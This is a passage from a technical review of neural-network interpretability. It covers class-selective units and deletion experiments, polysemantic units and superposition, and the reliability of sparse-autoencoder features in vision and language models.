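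Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s(r)), subject to Σ s(r) ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a blurred feature helps more than purifying a clean one. The solution isolates features down to a cut-off rank that grows as N^(1/β), and leaves the rest in superposition. A larger network therefore isolates more features, but it also spends much of its extra capacity on making the most important ones cleaner. The measured values of α would correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

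The model predicts that matched units become more specific in larger networks while unmatched units don't. To test this, the team showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most excited each unit in one family of vision models and asked whether the images reflected one coherent feature. The share of coherent units rose with network size among matched units and fell among the rest. Judging units by their top images has the same weakness as Szegedy and colleagues' comparison, although here both groups were judged the same way. If the result holds, the examples that recur across networks are a poor guide to the typical unit, especially in large networks.

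### High-low frequency selectivity in mice

"Zoom In" also described a more demanding test of whether features are general. If researchers discovered a previously unknown feature in artificial networks and then found it in animals, that would be very strong evidence. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

The mouse neurons that Ding and colleagues describe come close to fulfilling this. The team found that the two parts of a neuron's preferred image often differ in frequency, and they also tested whether the neurons respond to the borders of objects. They took outlines of birds from photographs, filled bird and background with stripes, and varied the width and angle of the stripes. In their model of 1,200 neurons, 99.1% responded most to an image containing a border. The two sides of the preferred border differed only in stripe width (that is, in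 frequency) for 39.2% of the neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Standard models of simple visual neurons mostly preferred a single uniform pattern.

This matches the proposed role of the units in InceptionV1, where high-low frequency detectors feed units that detect object boundaries. The border test used a trained convolutional network as a stand-in for the mice, which could exaggerate the resemblance. However, the team also showed images with one fixed part and one textured part to live mice, and the neurons responded 86% as strongly as they did to less constrained images. Mice don't learn ImageNet's categories, so the parallel suggests that this feature comes from the general structure of visual scenes and not from the labels.

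### Where meaningful features are scarce

Training doesn't always produce interpretable units. Olah reports that networks trained to play Atari games seem to mostly lack meaningful features. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Under their "diversity hypothesis", interpretable features form at a given level of abstraction only if the training examples are varied enough at that level. In CoinRun, a game with procedurally generated levels, they found that networks trained on more game levels had more interpretable features.

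An Atari game shows the same few figures against the same backgrounds, so a network can succeed with shortcuts that work only on those screens. A network that has to recognise dogs in thousands of different photographs needs something closer to a general dog detector. The comparison within CoinRun is more informative than the one between Atari and ImageNet, because it varies the number of levels within one kind of game. Its result also fits the surveys of image classifiers, in which the content of the training images appears to matter as well as the labels. A network can be well adapted to a narrow task without having features that people recognise, so the absence of such features doesn't mean that training failed to adapt the network.

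Even in InceptionV1, which learned from varied photographs, most units remained unexplained in 2020. Olah counted about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 units as quite well understood, including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 units of the first five layers, as in the group's own survey, about 845 of the 3,000 were in early vision. The remaining 2,155 or so would be about 24% of the units in the later layers.

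The estimate is the team's own judgement, and the team gave no criterion for "quite well". Its standard is still stricter than that of the AlexNet rating test, in which a unit passed if a short phrase fitted the patches that activated it most strongly, and 76% of conv5 units passed. The two figures probably differ more because of the standard of proof than because of the networks.

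## Class-selective units and what happens when they are removed

The units that people find easiest to recognise might not be necessary for a network's performance. Researchers test this by deleting a unit, which means fixing its activation at zero or another constant, and measuring how much worse the network performs. Most deletion studies rank units by how selectively they respond to one labelled class, such as "monarch butterfly", rather than by whether they respond to one describable feature. Much of the dispute over single units comes from treating results about classes as results about features.

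The usual measure is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over all positions in an image, and then over all test images of each class. If m is the mean for the class with the highest response and r is the mean for all other classes, then

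selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r).

The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

When there are many classes, a unit can have a high index even if most of the images that activate it come from outside its preferred class. Suppose a test set has 50 images from each of 1,000 classes, and a unit outputs 10 for all 50 images of its preferred class, 10 for 1% of the other 49,950, and 0 for the rest. Then m is 10, r is 0.1, and the index is 9.9/10.1, or 0.98. But 1% of 49,950 is about 500, so only 50 of the roughly 550 images that activate the unit, or 9%, belong to the preferred class.

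### Butterfly units that mostly fire for other things

Real units behave much like this one. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet. They examined conv5 and the two fully connected layers after it, fc6 and fc7, where each unit takes input from the whole previous layer and has no position in the image. They tested the units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

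Of the 2,239 units they tested in fc7, 1,487 had a selectivity index above 0.9. Far fewer passed a test based on the 60 images that most excite a unit. In only 14 units did more than 90% of those images come from one class. Unit fc6.1199 did well on both measures, but others gave a different picture:

| Measure for unit fc6.1199 | Result |
|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Monarch butterflies among the 60 strongest images | 59 |
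| Share of all 1,241 monarch images that those 59 make up | 5% |
| Monarch images that leave the unit at zero | 72 |
| Images above the best threshold that are not monarchs | over 99% |

The best threshold is the one that maximizes informedness, which is the share of monarchs above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. No hidden unit cleanly separated its class from the others. In the unit that came closest, only 8% of the monarch images produced a higher activation than every non-monarch image. Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

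The 99% figure is high largely because any one class is rare. Monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the images, so a threshold that admitted 10% of the other images would let in about 72,000 of them, against at most 1,241 monarchs. A hidden unit also doesn't have to identify the class alone, because the next layer combines it with thousands of others. Gale and colleagues themselves suggest that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If so, the unit may detect that feature well even though it detects monarchs poorly, but class labels alone can't show whether it does.

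They also tested three units that the Network Dissection program had rated as the best bus detectors in versions of GoogLeNet and VGG-16. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but none of the three came near the usual standard for an object detector, which requires 75% of the images that activate a unit most strongly to share a class. Part of this disagreement may come from the labels. Network Dissection counts every labelled bus, whereas an ImageNet photograph has a single label, so a response to a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" counts against the unit.

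### Why a curve detector scores low

Suppose a unit outputs 10 for any image that contains a curve at a certain angle and 0 for any other image. Suppose also that such curves appear in 60% of clock photographs, the highest rate for any class, and in 40% of photographs of other things. Then m is 6, r is 4, and the index is only 0.2, although the unit responds only to these curves. These numbers are invented, but *Curve detectors* found that unit 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases, while a single class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet.

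Conversely, a unit can be highly class-selective even though no single feature describes it. For example, a unit that responds to ladders, hoses and red paint might fire almost only for fire engines, so its class selectivity would be close to 1.

Between these extremes, the index scores a general feature as if it were impure. A unit that gave 10 to every dog and 0 to everything else would have an m of 10 and an r of about 0.99, since about 99 of the other 999 ImageNet classes are also kinds of dog. Its index would be 0.82, lower than that of most real units in fc7. Different measures can also link the same unit to very different classes, as they do for AlexNet's conv5.183. In Gale and colleagues' experiment, people described images optimized to activate this unit as "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average response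 was "monitor".

Feature-specific units may therefore be important even if class-selective units are not. A network could depend heavily on its curve and dog detectors and still lose little when researchers delete the units with the highest class-selectivity index.

### Deleting selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a small fully connected one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They deleted one unit at a time by setting it to zero and measured the change in the loss on test images. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, deleting those units should raise the loss most. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to raise the loss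 less. In the ImageNet network, deleting highly selective units did no more harm than deleting others.

Depth may account for part of the negative correlation. Selectivity rises with depth, and deletions do more damage in early layers, so pooling layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any of them. When the team analysed each layer separately, most of the correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The later-layer result is the relevant one for whether later layers are adapted to the task.

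The damage also depends on the constant used. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation hurt the CIFAR-10 network more than fixing them at zero. A likely reason is that ReLU leaves many units at zero for most images, so the next layer rarely receives the average value during training. The researchers otherwise used zero throughout.

The same study suggests that deleting any single unit from a network that generalises well should have little effect, because such networks evidently depend less on any one unit or direction. The researchers trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. When they deleted more and more units in random order, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Adding random noise to all the units at once, which disturbs a trained layer along random directions, also hurt the memorising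 networks more. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a DeepMind blog post by Morcos and Barrett (2018), summarizes the result by saying that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones. The post counts a neuron as easy to interpret if it is active for only one category. By that definition, a curve detector is a confusing neuron, because it responds to clocks, cups and wheels. The original paper is more careful. It warns that finding the best input for a single unit "may be misleading" as a way to understand networks, but says the team hadn't measured feature selectivity and didn't know whether the result applied to it.

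### Damage to particular classes

A unit that fires for only one ImageNet class outputs zero for images of the other 999, so setting it to zero can change the network's answer for at most 0.1% of the test images. An average over all classes will therefore make the unit look unimportant, even if the network depends on it to recognize that one class.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the deletions and recorded the accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained either on ImageNet or on the 365 scene classes of Places. Unit 115 in conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". Because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, a 23-point loss in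 one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Deleting a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, deletion lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

These are losses for the worst-hit class, and the largest of 365 changes would be sizeable even if deletion had only random effects. The team checked this by deleting random directions in the same trained layer. They rotated the layer's activations, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotated back. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, the worst-hit class lost less than when they deleted a unit. So single units differ from random directions in how the network uses them, as well as in how well they match named concepts. Like other comparisons with random directions, this one can't show what training added.

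Zhou and colleagues confirmed that deleting more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its deletion hurt the worst-hit class. This relationship was weaker when they ranked units by how well they matched a Network Dissection concept, which they attributed to such units contributing to many classes. One unit responds to trade signs on a white background, and deleting it reduced accuracy on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". These classes have little in common except the feature, so in this case a description of the feature explains the damage better than any class name.

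Zhou and colleagues tested how well a unit's responses reveal its function by building a simple classifier to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when the unit was removed. They used units from three networks for training and units from two others, with different starting weights, for testing. The classifier was right about 38% of the time using class selectivity and 39% using matches to concepts, while picking one of the 365 classes at random would be right less than 0.3% of the time. A unit's responses therefore help predict its function, although most of the predictions were wrong.

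Deleting groups of units had larger effects. The team removed units one at a time, each time picking the one whose loss would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Five deletions lowered that class's accuracy by 28% on average and ten by more than 40%, while deleting random units made almost no difference. Because the units were selected this way, the same deletions would probably reduce accuracy less on new images. Still, the contrast with random deletion suggests that a class depends on a fairly small group of units in this layer.

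### Units that help one class and hurt the others

Removing units can worsen performance on some classes and improve it on others. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, deleted each of the 4,096 units in fc6 and in fc7 of AlexNet and VGG-19. A typical deletion raised the loss by less than 0.1%. Deleting more selective units again tended to do less damage. The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 in AlexNet's fc6 and −0.09 in its fc7, and −0.32 and −0.10 in the same layers of VGG-19.

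Deleting some selective units even reduced the loss. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 such units in AlexNet's fc6, all with above-average selectivity. Deleting a typical one made the network worse at the unit's own category and better at the others. This fits a unit that raises its own category's score whenever it fires, including when it fires on images of other categories. Deleting it removes both the correct support and the false alarms.

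They then deleted all but 1,000 units, varying the proportions of more and less selective units that remained, and measured accuracy. Networks that kept a mixture did better than those that kept only one kind. So the units that seem useless or harmful when deleted one at a time contribute something as a group.

The study's "non-selective" units can still be quite selective, because they include every unit whose index is below the median, which is 0.90 in AlexNet's fc6. The article's example has an index of 0.71, so it responds about six times as strongly to its best category as to the others. The perfect dog detector described earlier, with an index of 0.82, would also count as non-selective. Kanda and colleagues concede that "relatively non-selective" might be a better term. The importance of these units is compatible with the importance of features that many classes share.

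The choice of images also inflates the index. Kanda and colleagues used only the five photographs per category that the network recognised best. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for a random 5% of images, regardless of category, and 0 for the rest. Among 1,000 categories of five images each, there is about a 69% chance that at least one category has three or more images that activate the unit. A category with three such images has a mean output of 6, compared with about 0.5 for the others, so the unit would have an index of 0.85 despite having no category preference. With so few images per category, a high index may only mean that the unit fires rarely.

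### When a deleted unit has a substitute

Deleting one unit at a time can also miss a feature that the network depends on, if several units carry it. Suppose units A and B both output 1 when the image contains a floppy ear, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(A + B − 0.5). That unit outputs 1.5 with both intact, 0.5 without A, and 0 without either. An output of 0.5 may be enough for the network to classify the image as a dog. In that case, deleting either unit alone would make it look unimportant, although the network needs at least one of them to detect the ear. This plausibly happens with the curve detectors in mixed3b, because units with neighbouring orientations respond to some of the same curves.

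A 2018 study by Amjad, Liu and Geiger, cited in Leavitt and Morcos's *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), provides some direct evidence of this problem. Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that selectivity doesn't predict the effect of deleting a single unit. But when they deleted units cumulatively, selectivity appeared to be beneficial.

Training can also shift specialised information from one layer to another. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout, randomly switching off half of the conv5 units at each step so that the network had to manage without any particular unit. Afterwards, deleting a single conv5 unit did much less damage to the worst-hit class, and fewer units in the layer matched a concept. But deletions in conv4 did more damage than before. Part of the network's dependence on specialised units had moved a layer earlier, which a researcher examining only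 conv5 would have missed. The network was also 2% less accurate.

As Leavitt and Morcos point out, a deletion experiment measures the effect of removing a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit present. Even a perfect experiment can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place.

### Training against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They calculated the selectivity index of every unit during training and added its average, S, to the loss:

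loss = classification loss − α · S.

Training lowers the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The researchers averaged selectivity within each layer, then across layers, and left out the output layer, which has to be selective. They trained 20 copies of each network for each setting, on CIFAR-10 or on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
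|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 2.5 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of about 20 | down about 2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 5 | down 0.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 10 | down about 1% |

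Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, even the smallest reward tested lowered it significantly, and the largest reduced it to about 25%. Reducing selectivity improved accuracy in only one of the three set-ups, so the results are stronger evidence that networks can do without most of their selectivity than that selectivity is harmful.

A network could reduce the penalty without losing class information by moving it from individual units into combinations of units, as a rotated layer does. To check for this, the researchers searched each layer for the linear combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations fell as the penalty grew, so the network had not simply moved it out of individual units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it stayed about the same at every penalty strength. These layers still contained directions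 that separated the classes, even when their individual units had become less selective. A late layer can therefore be well adapted to the task without much class selectivity in its units.

These experiments concern class selectivity, which is already low in curve detectors, so the penalty would barely affect them. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study of a simple visual feature with the opposite result. Ukita (2018) found that networks whose units were more selective for edge orientation generalised better, and that deleting the most orientation-selective units did more harm than deleting the least selective ones. Orientation is much closer than any ImageNet class to what curve detectors respond to. A single study of a low-level feature can't establish that feature-specific units matter in later layers, but it shows that the result for classes doesn't hold for every kind of selectivity.

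### The first pass through the data

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why ordinary training produces class-selective units if networks don't need them. The researchers followed a ResNet-50 through 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's successive groups of layers. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

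Ranadive and colleagues deleted units at different points in training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the first three groups of layers, random deletion did more harm at every stage. Deleting the selective units did more damage early in training than later in two of these groups, and the trend was less clear in the other. In the last group, which is closest to the output, deleting the most selective units was more harmful throughout training, so this study found that selective units there do matter more, even for overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues had found no such relationship in later layers. Redundancy could explain the difference, since they deleted units one at a time, while Ranadive and colleagues deleted progressively larger sets.

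The team also applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three groups, starting at different times. A strong penalty (α = −20) from the start of training significantly lowered the final accuracy. Starting the same penalty at the end of the first epoch, or of any of the next few, did almost no harm. When the team switched off the early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

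The timing of the strong penalty seems to matter, not just its size. At an average selectivity of 0.3, the penalty would add 6 to the loss, which is large even at the start of training, when guessing among 1,000 classes gives a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. But the classification loss shrinks as the network learns, so the same penalty should be relatively larger later in training, when it turned out to be nearly harmless. A weak penalty (α = −1) made little difference whenever it began.

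Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early in training the network behaves almost like a single linear step, so early layers pick up crude cues for particular classes and later layers pass them on. In support, they found that the activations of early and late layers were much more similar in the first few epochs than afterwards. On this view, the selective units that remain in the early and middle layers are left over from this stage. The explanation is speculative, and the team says it doesn't yet know how these units help training. It is consistent with results from Zimmermann and colleagues, whose score for predictable units in the same kind of network also peaked after one epoch and then slowly declined.

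### Recent tests on sound and radar

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) treats the two 2018 results as compatible, accepting both that selectivity doesn't predict a unit's contribution to generalization and that a few units dominate the accuracy of particular classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a deletion experiment on a general-purpose audio model that produced the same pattern as Zhou and colleagues' work on images. Zeroing 26 units specific to both classical music and jazz affected how well the model classified genres, whereas deleting randomly chosen units made no difference.

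Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a vision transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images. Such images contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes reconstruction worse. The team found 36 units that responded selectively to speckle even with parts of the image hidden. They then gave the network a noisy image but set those units to the activations they had for a clean version of the same scene. Reconstruction became slightly worse, by 2.5% of the loss that the noise had caused, whereas it should have improved if speckle did its damage through those units.

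The researchers chose a different set of 64 units, all in the first layer they examined, by estimating how much each unit's change would affect the reconstruction. Restoring these units recovered 44.1% of the loss on new scenes, while random sets of 64 units from the same layer recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. When the researchers restored the 64 units but held the speckle-selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5% of the improvement remained.

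Speckle is a property of the image, not a class, so this experiment does concern feature selectivity. It also avoids a weakness of deletion, because the network could produce the restored activations itself. But Singh and Krishna tested a feature that the network needs to ignore when it reconstructs a scene. A unit that detects noise may contribute little to a picture of fields and buildings, whereas a unit that detects dogs' heads obviously provides evidence about a dog's breed. Their finding is a good reason not to infer a unit's function from its responses alone, but it is weaker evidence about features that help with the task.

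### What this means for studying single units

The deletion studies show that a unit's class selectivity is not enough to assume that the network as a whole depends on it, but studying single units can still be useful. In the later layers of AlexNet, removing a unit often markedly reduces performance on a few classes, and the unit's visible features often explain which ones. Someone who wants to know why a network fails on bedrooms would learn more from a unit that detects beds than from a random direction in activation space.

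To test the importance of a well-described feature, researchers would need to delete every unit that carries it and measure performance on images where it should matter. For curves, that means removing the ten detectors and the units that fill the gaps between them, then testing the network on classes that differ mainly in their curves. Deleting an equal number of other units with similar average activations would provide a control. The reported deletion of a single dog-head unit used the right kind of prediction, that the network would do worse on animals facing one way, but no published deletion study has tested such predictions on a large set of feature-specific units.

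Class-specific damage from removing units is better evidence than a count of detectors that later layers are adapted to the task, because it shows that the network uses those units to tell its classes apart. But in the penalty experiments, networks reached the same accuracy with much less selective units, so a layer without class-selective units may be just as well adapted as one full of them.

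## Units that respond to several unrelated things

In Leavitt and Morcos's penalty experiments, late layers kept directions that separated the classes even when individual units had become less selective. Ordinary training may also spread features over several units. InceptionV1 contains many units that respond to unrelated things, and each may carry parts of several features.

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One example is 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars share some subtle property that excites the unit, but rejected the idea because its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things.

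The car unit in mixed4c seems to respond only to cars, but the units that carry the car feature in the next layer mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from everything else, difficulty in telling cars from dogs can't be the reason for mixing the two. This is evidence against the idea that units like 4e:55 exist because detecting cats and detecting cars involve so many of the same steps that the network can't separate them.

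Olah and colleagues attribute this mixing of unrelated features in one unit to superposition. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, a later layer can distinguish them even when one unit responds to both, so the network doesn't need a unit that responds only to cars.

Their argument deals well with the first explanation, but it doesn't show that the layer has too few units. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that rotating the features away from the units, as in the random-rotation test, can produce mixed units even when there are enough units for every feature. Superposition requires more features than units, and nobody has a full list of the features in any layer of InceptionV1.

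### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks small enough to know every feature. If x is the list of feature values, the network computes

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h has fewer entries than x. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and training aims to make x′ match x.

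Suppose there are three features and two units, A and B, and the features' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, the network multiplies A and B by the two numbers in its direction and adds the results. With b = 0 and features that are either 0 or 1, this gives:

| Active features | A | B | Readouts before ReLU | Readouts after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
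| first only | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two values of −0.5 in the first row are interference. The directions aren't perpendicular, so an active feature also changes the readouts of the others. ReLU removes the interference completely when only one feature is active. When two features are active, each of their readouts is half of what it should be, and when three are active, all the readouts are zero.

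How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared error is

3p²(1 − p) · 0.5 + p³ · 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The alternative is to give two features a unit each and always guess the average value, p, for the third. That has an average squared error of p(1 − p).

| Probability that a feature is active | Error, three features sharing | Error, two features with their own units |
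|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1/10 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Sharing units is worse for common features, but it cuts the error by a factor of about 65 for features that are active 1% of the time.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues found that training alone can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They gave a network two hidden dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When all the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions that form a pentagon in the paper's diagram. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The team cautions that it's very unclear which of these findings carry over to real networks.

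One difference is that the hidden values in this toy model can be negative, whereas the units of InceptionV1 output zero or more. The same trick works with non-negative values if the network uses combinations. For example, let unit A alone mean "terrier", unit B alone mean "husky", and both together mean "car":

terrier = ReLU(A − B), husky = ReLU(B − A), car = ReLU(A + B − 1).

One unit responds to terriers and cars, and the other responds to huskies and cars. Neither is specific to one feature, but the next layer can recover all three, because a car activates both units and each dog activates only one. When a terrier and a husky appear together, they also activate both units, so the next layer wrongly detects a car and no dogs. Most ImageNet photographs centre on one object, so a network trained on them would rarely make this error.

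### Separating the features again

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo such mixing. It takes the activations x of a layer in a trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and computes

f = ReLU(Ux + c), then x̂ = d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ is the activation of the corresponding feature, and m is usually several times the number of units. Training adjusts U, c and all the directions to minimize

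‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The second penalizes feature activations, and a larger λ leads to fewer active features. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations.

In the example with dogs and cars, a photograph of a car gives A = 1 and B = 1. The autoencoder could reconstruct this by activating "terrier" and "husky" at 1 each, for a total of 2. With a separate direction for cars, (0.71, 0.71), one activation of 1.41 is enough, so the penalty favours learning a car feature. But the loss doesn't depend on what a feature means or whether the network uses it, so the penalty would favour a single direction for any combination that turns up often, even if later layers never treat it as one thing.

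Gorton found the features that fill gaps between the ten curve detectors by training autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. The training data were activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. The autoencoder for mixed3b had eight features for every unit and covered only the 5×5 branch, which contains the curve detectors.

The autoencoders also split several mixed units. Unit 3b:376, which responds to object boundaries, most strongly those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and a fur feature. Unit 44 in the second convolutional layer, which earlier researchers could not categorise, split into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and more complex striped patterns. Gorton suspected that the double feature left over from the double curve detector 3b:359 was a failure of the autoencoder, because the feature shrank as λ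 rose. That is plausible, but it means that how completely a unit splits depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't try to show how typical they are. The work also focused on one branch. Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay within the branch with the most suitable filter size, but later autoencoders trained on the whole layer found many features spread across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their weight in the 5×5 branch. In preliminary results for mixed5b, a layer near the output, only a small fraction of features were concentrated this way. Curve detectors, which researchers have studied most, may therefore be unusually easy to find in single units.

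### Later networks, repeated runs

Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to much larger vision models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained them on four models, including DINOv2, and found that they reconstructed activations better than older methods with the same number of active features. But the features changed when the team retrained the autoencoders from different random starting values. The team matched the feature directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For DINOv2 the average was only about 0.5. In one example, the second most important feature for rabbits in one run had no close counterpart in the other.

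The team takes 0.5 to mean, roughly, that half the features reappear in a rerun. But the average would also be 0.5 if every feature's direction moved by 60 degrees, so we can't tell from the score alone how many features are reliable.

Their remedy was to require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which made repeated runs agree much better. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the improvement to something else. All the runs with the new method had started from the same directions. Giving a standard autoencoder the same advantage made its runs even more alike. The distance here is one minus the average cosine similarity:

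| Autoencoder on DINOv2 | Distance between runs | Variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| standard, different starts | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| averages of real activations, same start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| standard, same start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The vision test used only photographs of rabbits. Still, the criticism is sound, because agreement between runs is evidence of real structure only if the runs could have produced different results.

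The problem is as serious in language models, where researchers have examined it in more detail. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two runs on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of what the model actually uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more encouraging results from 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction, even when the team removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features also lay in much the same region of activation space in each run, so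 the runs seem to have divided that region differently. The practical lesson for vision models is to report which features reappear across runs, not just an average.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee understandable features either. Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of vision model, image collection and autoencoder, and every combination reconstructed at least 89% of the variation in the activations. Yet their caption-based score, where 1 means perfect predictions, never averaged more than 0.44. One autoencoder reconstructed 95% of the variation but scored 0.02. Poor captions could account for some of the low scores. The team checked the score against people's predictions for only two features, one for branches and one for water.

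Averages can also hide mixed features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders for language models and weighted each feature by its share of the total activation. The features with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret and more often near-copies of one another. Most scores count every feature equally, so a large number of clean but rarely active features can make an autoencoder look better than it is. Nobody has shown this pattern in vision models, but an average over features would hide it there too.

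One way to avoid reconstruction errors is to split the units themselves. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) starts from the image positions that most strongly activate a unit. At each position, it multiplies every input by its weight to see where the activation comes from, then groups positions with similar sources. It divides the unit's weights among subunits, one per group, so that the subunits always add up to the original pre-activation and the network's output doesn't change. In one example from DINOv2, a unit that responded to several unrelated kinds of image split into subunits that were each more coherent.

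For 4e:55, this method should work if cat faces and car fronts reach the unit through different inputs. However, it uses only strong activations, so it could miss anything that excites a unit weakly. And because it splits each unit separately, it wouldn't recover a car feature spread across many dog units.

### Features that form a continuous family

The methods described so far, apart from splitting units, assume that a feature is a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this is often wrong. A property such as temperature or the orientation of a curve varies continuously, and its values can lie along a bent line or surface in activation space. An autoencoder may cover that shape with many features that each respond to a small part of it, or use a few shared features as coordinates for the whole. In language models,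 Bhalla and colleagues found an untidy mixture of the two. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of one feature for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of a single temperature scale.

This would explain some of the disagreement between runs. Suppose a layer stores a curve's orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, using only positive activations. If one run learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another learns 60, 180 and 300, both reconstruct the circle perfectly. But each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts in the other run, so the similarity score is 0.5, the same as the value for DINOv2.

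In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues also applied their block-based autoencoders to DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Each block could use up to 16 dimensions but used about three on average. One block covered a range from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. Another followed the lighting of a scene. When the team moved the sun around three-dimensional models, the block's activation changed consistently across different objects. The blocks also gave a shorter description of the activations than single directions did, at the same accuracy.

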